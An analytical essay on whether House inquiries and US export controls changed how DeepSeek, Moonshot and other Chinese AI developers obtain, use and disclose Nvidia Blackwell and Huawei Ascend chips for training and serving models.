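The House inquiry did not visibly discourage DeepSeek from using advanced American chips. A year after the Select Committee's report, the company released two V4 models that carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The newest models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group that Will DePue could test carry the same traces, although the report was not about those companies. A strong deterrent should have made DeepSeek behave differently from its competitors. The inquiry may still have made DeepSeek more careful about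 where it used the chips or who it got them through, neither of which is publicly known.

Alibaba has rented American chips in Southeast Asia, and ByteDance was reportedly having them installed there. The export controls explain these arrangements better than the congressional inquiries do, because renting chips abroad was generally lawful. BIS's new rule on remote access could reverse the incentive to use chips abroad. If the two companies leave data centres in Southeast Asia around 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing operators to get a licence, the rule will be the obvious reason.

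Neither company had given up on buying Nvidia's chips for use in China. Both sent Teter their edits to the draft conditions for H200 sales around early 2026, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had already decided to rely on Huawei.

DeepSeek has moved some of its work to Chinese chips. In December 2026 it said Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. "Substantial" could mean almost any share of the traffic. Handling live traffic means answering users' requests, not training a model, so the statement does not contradict the evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells when it began training V4.

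DeepSeek could have moved towards Huawei for several other reasons, and a congressional inquiry adds little to them. Export controls make Nvidia's best chips hard to obtain, and Nvidia stopped shipping even its licensed Hopper chips to China in November. The Chinese government has also been openly suspicious of American hardware since at least July 2025.

Moonshot, which no House report had singled out, seems to divide its chips in a similar way. It reportedly trained Kimi K3 on Blackwells but runs it for users on the less powerful H20. A developer short of the best chips would naturally save them for training and serve customers with whatever else it could get. For both companies, chip supply is therefore a more convincing explanation than pressure from Congress.

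### Are Chinese developers disclosing less?

DeepSeek was unusually open about the hardware behind V3 in December 2024. Outsiders learned the probable type of chip behind V4 from DePue's analysis of the model's weights, not from DeepSeek. The company now seems more willing to discuss the Huawei chips that run its models than the chips used to train them.

The inquiries may have contributed to this silence about hardware. In his January 2026 letter, Moolenaar used DeepSeek's own figure for GPU-hours to argue against selling it chips, which is a good reason for a developer to publish less. But DeepSeek had a stronger reason to keep quiet about Blackwells, because nobody could legally send them to China without a licence. Developers that no committee has investigated are also often silent about their hardware.

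DePue's method works only on models whose weights are public. A developer that wanted to hide its chips could stop releasing weights, which would deprive investigators of their best public evidence about training hardware. The developer would also lose the outside users who download and build on its models, which would seriously hurt most Chinese developers.
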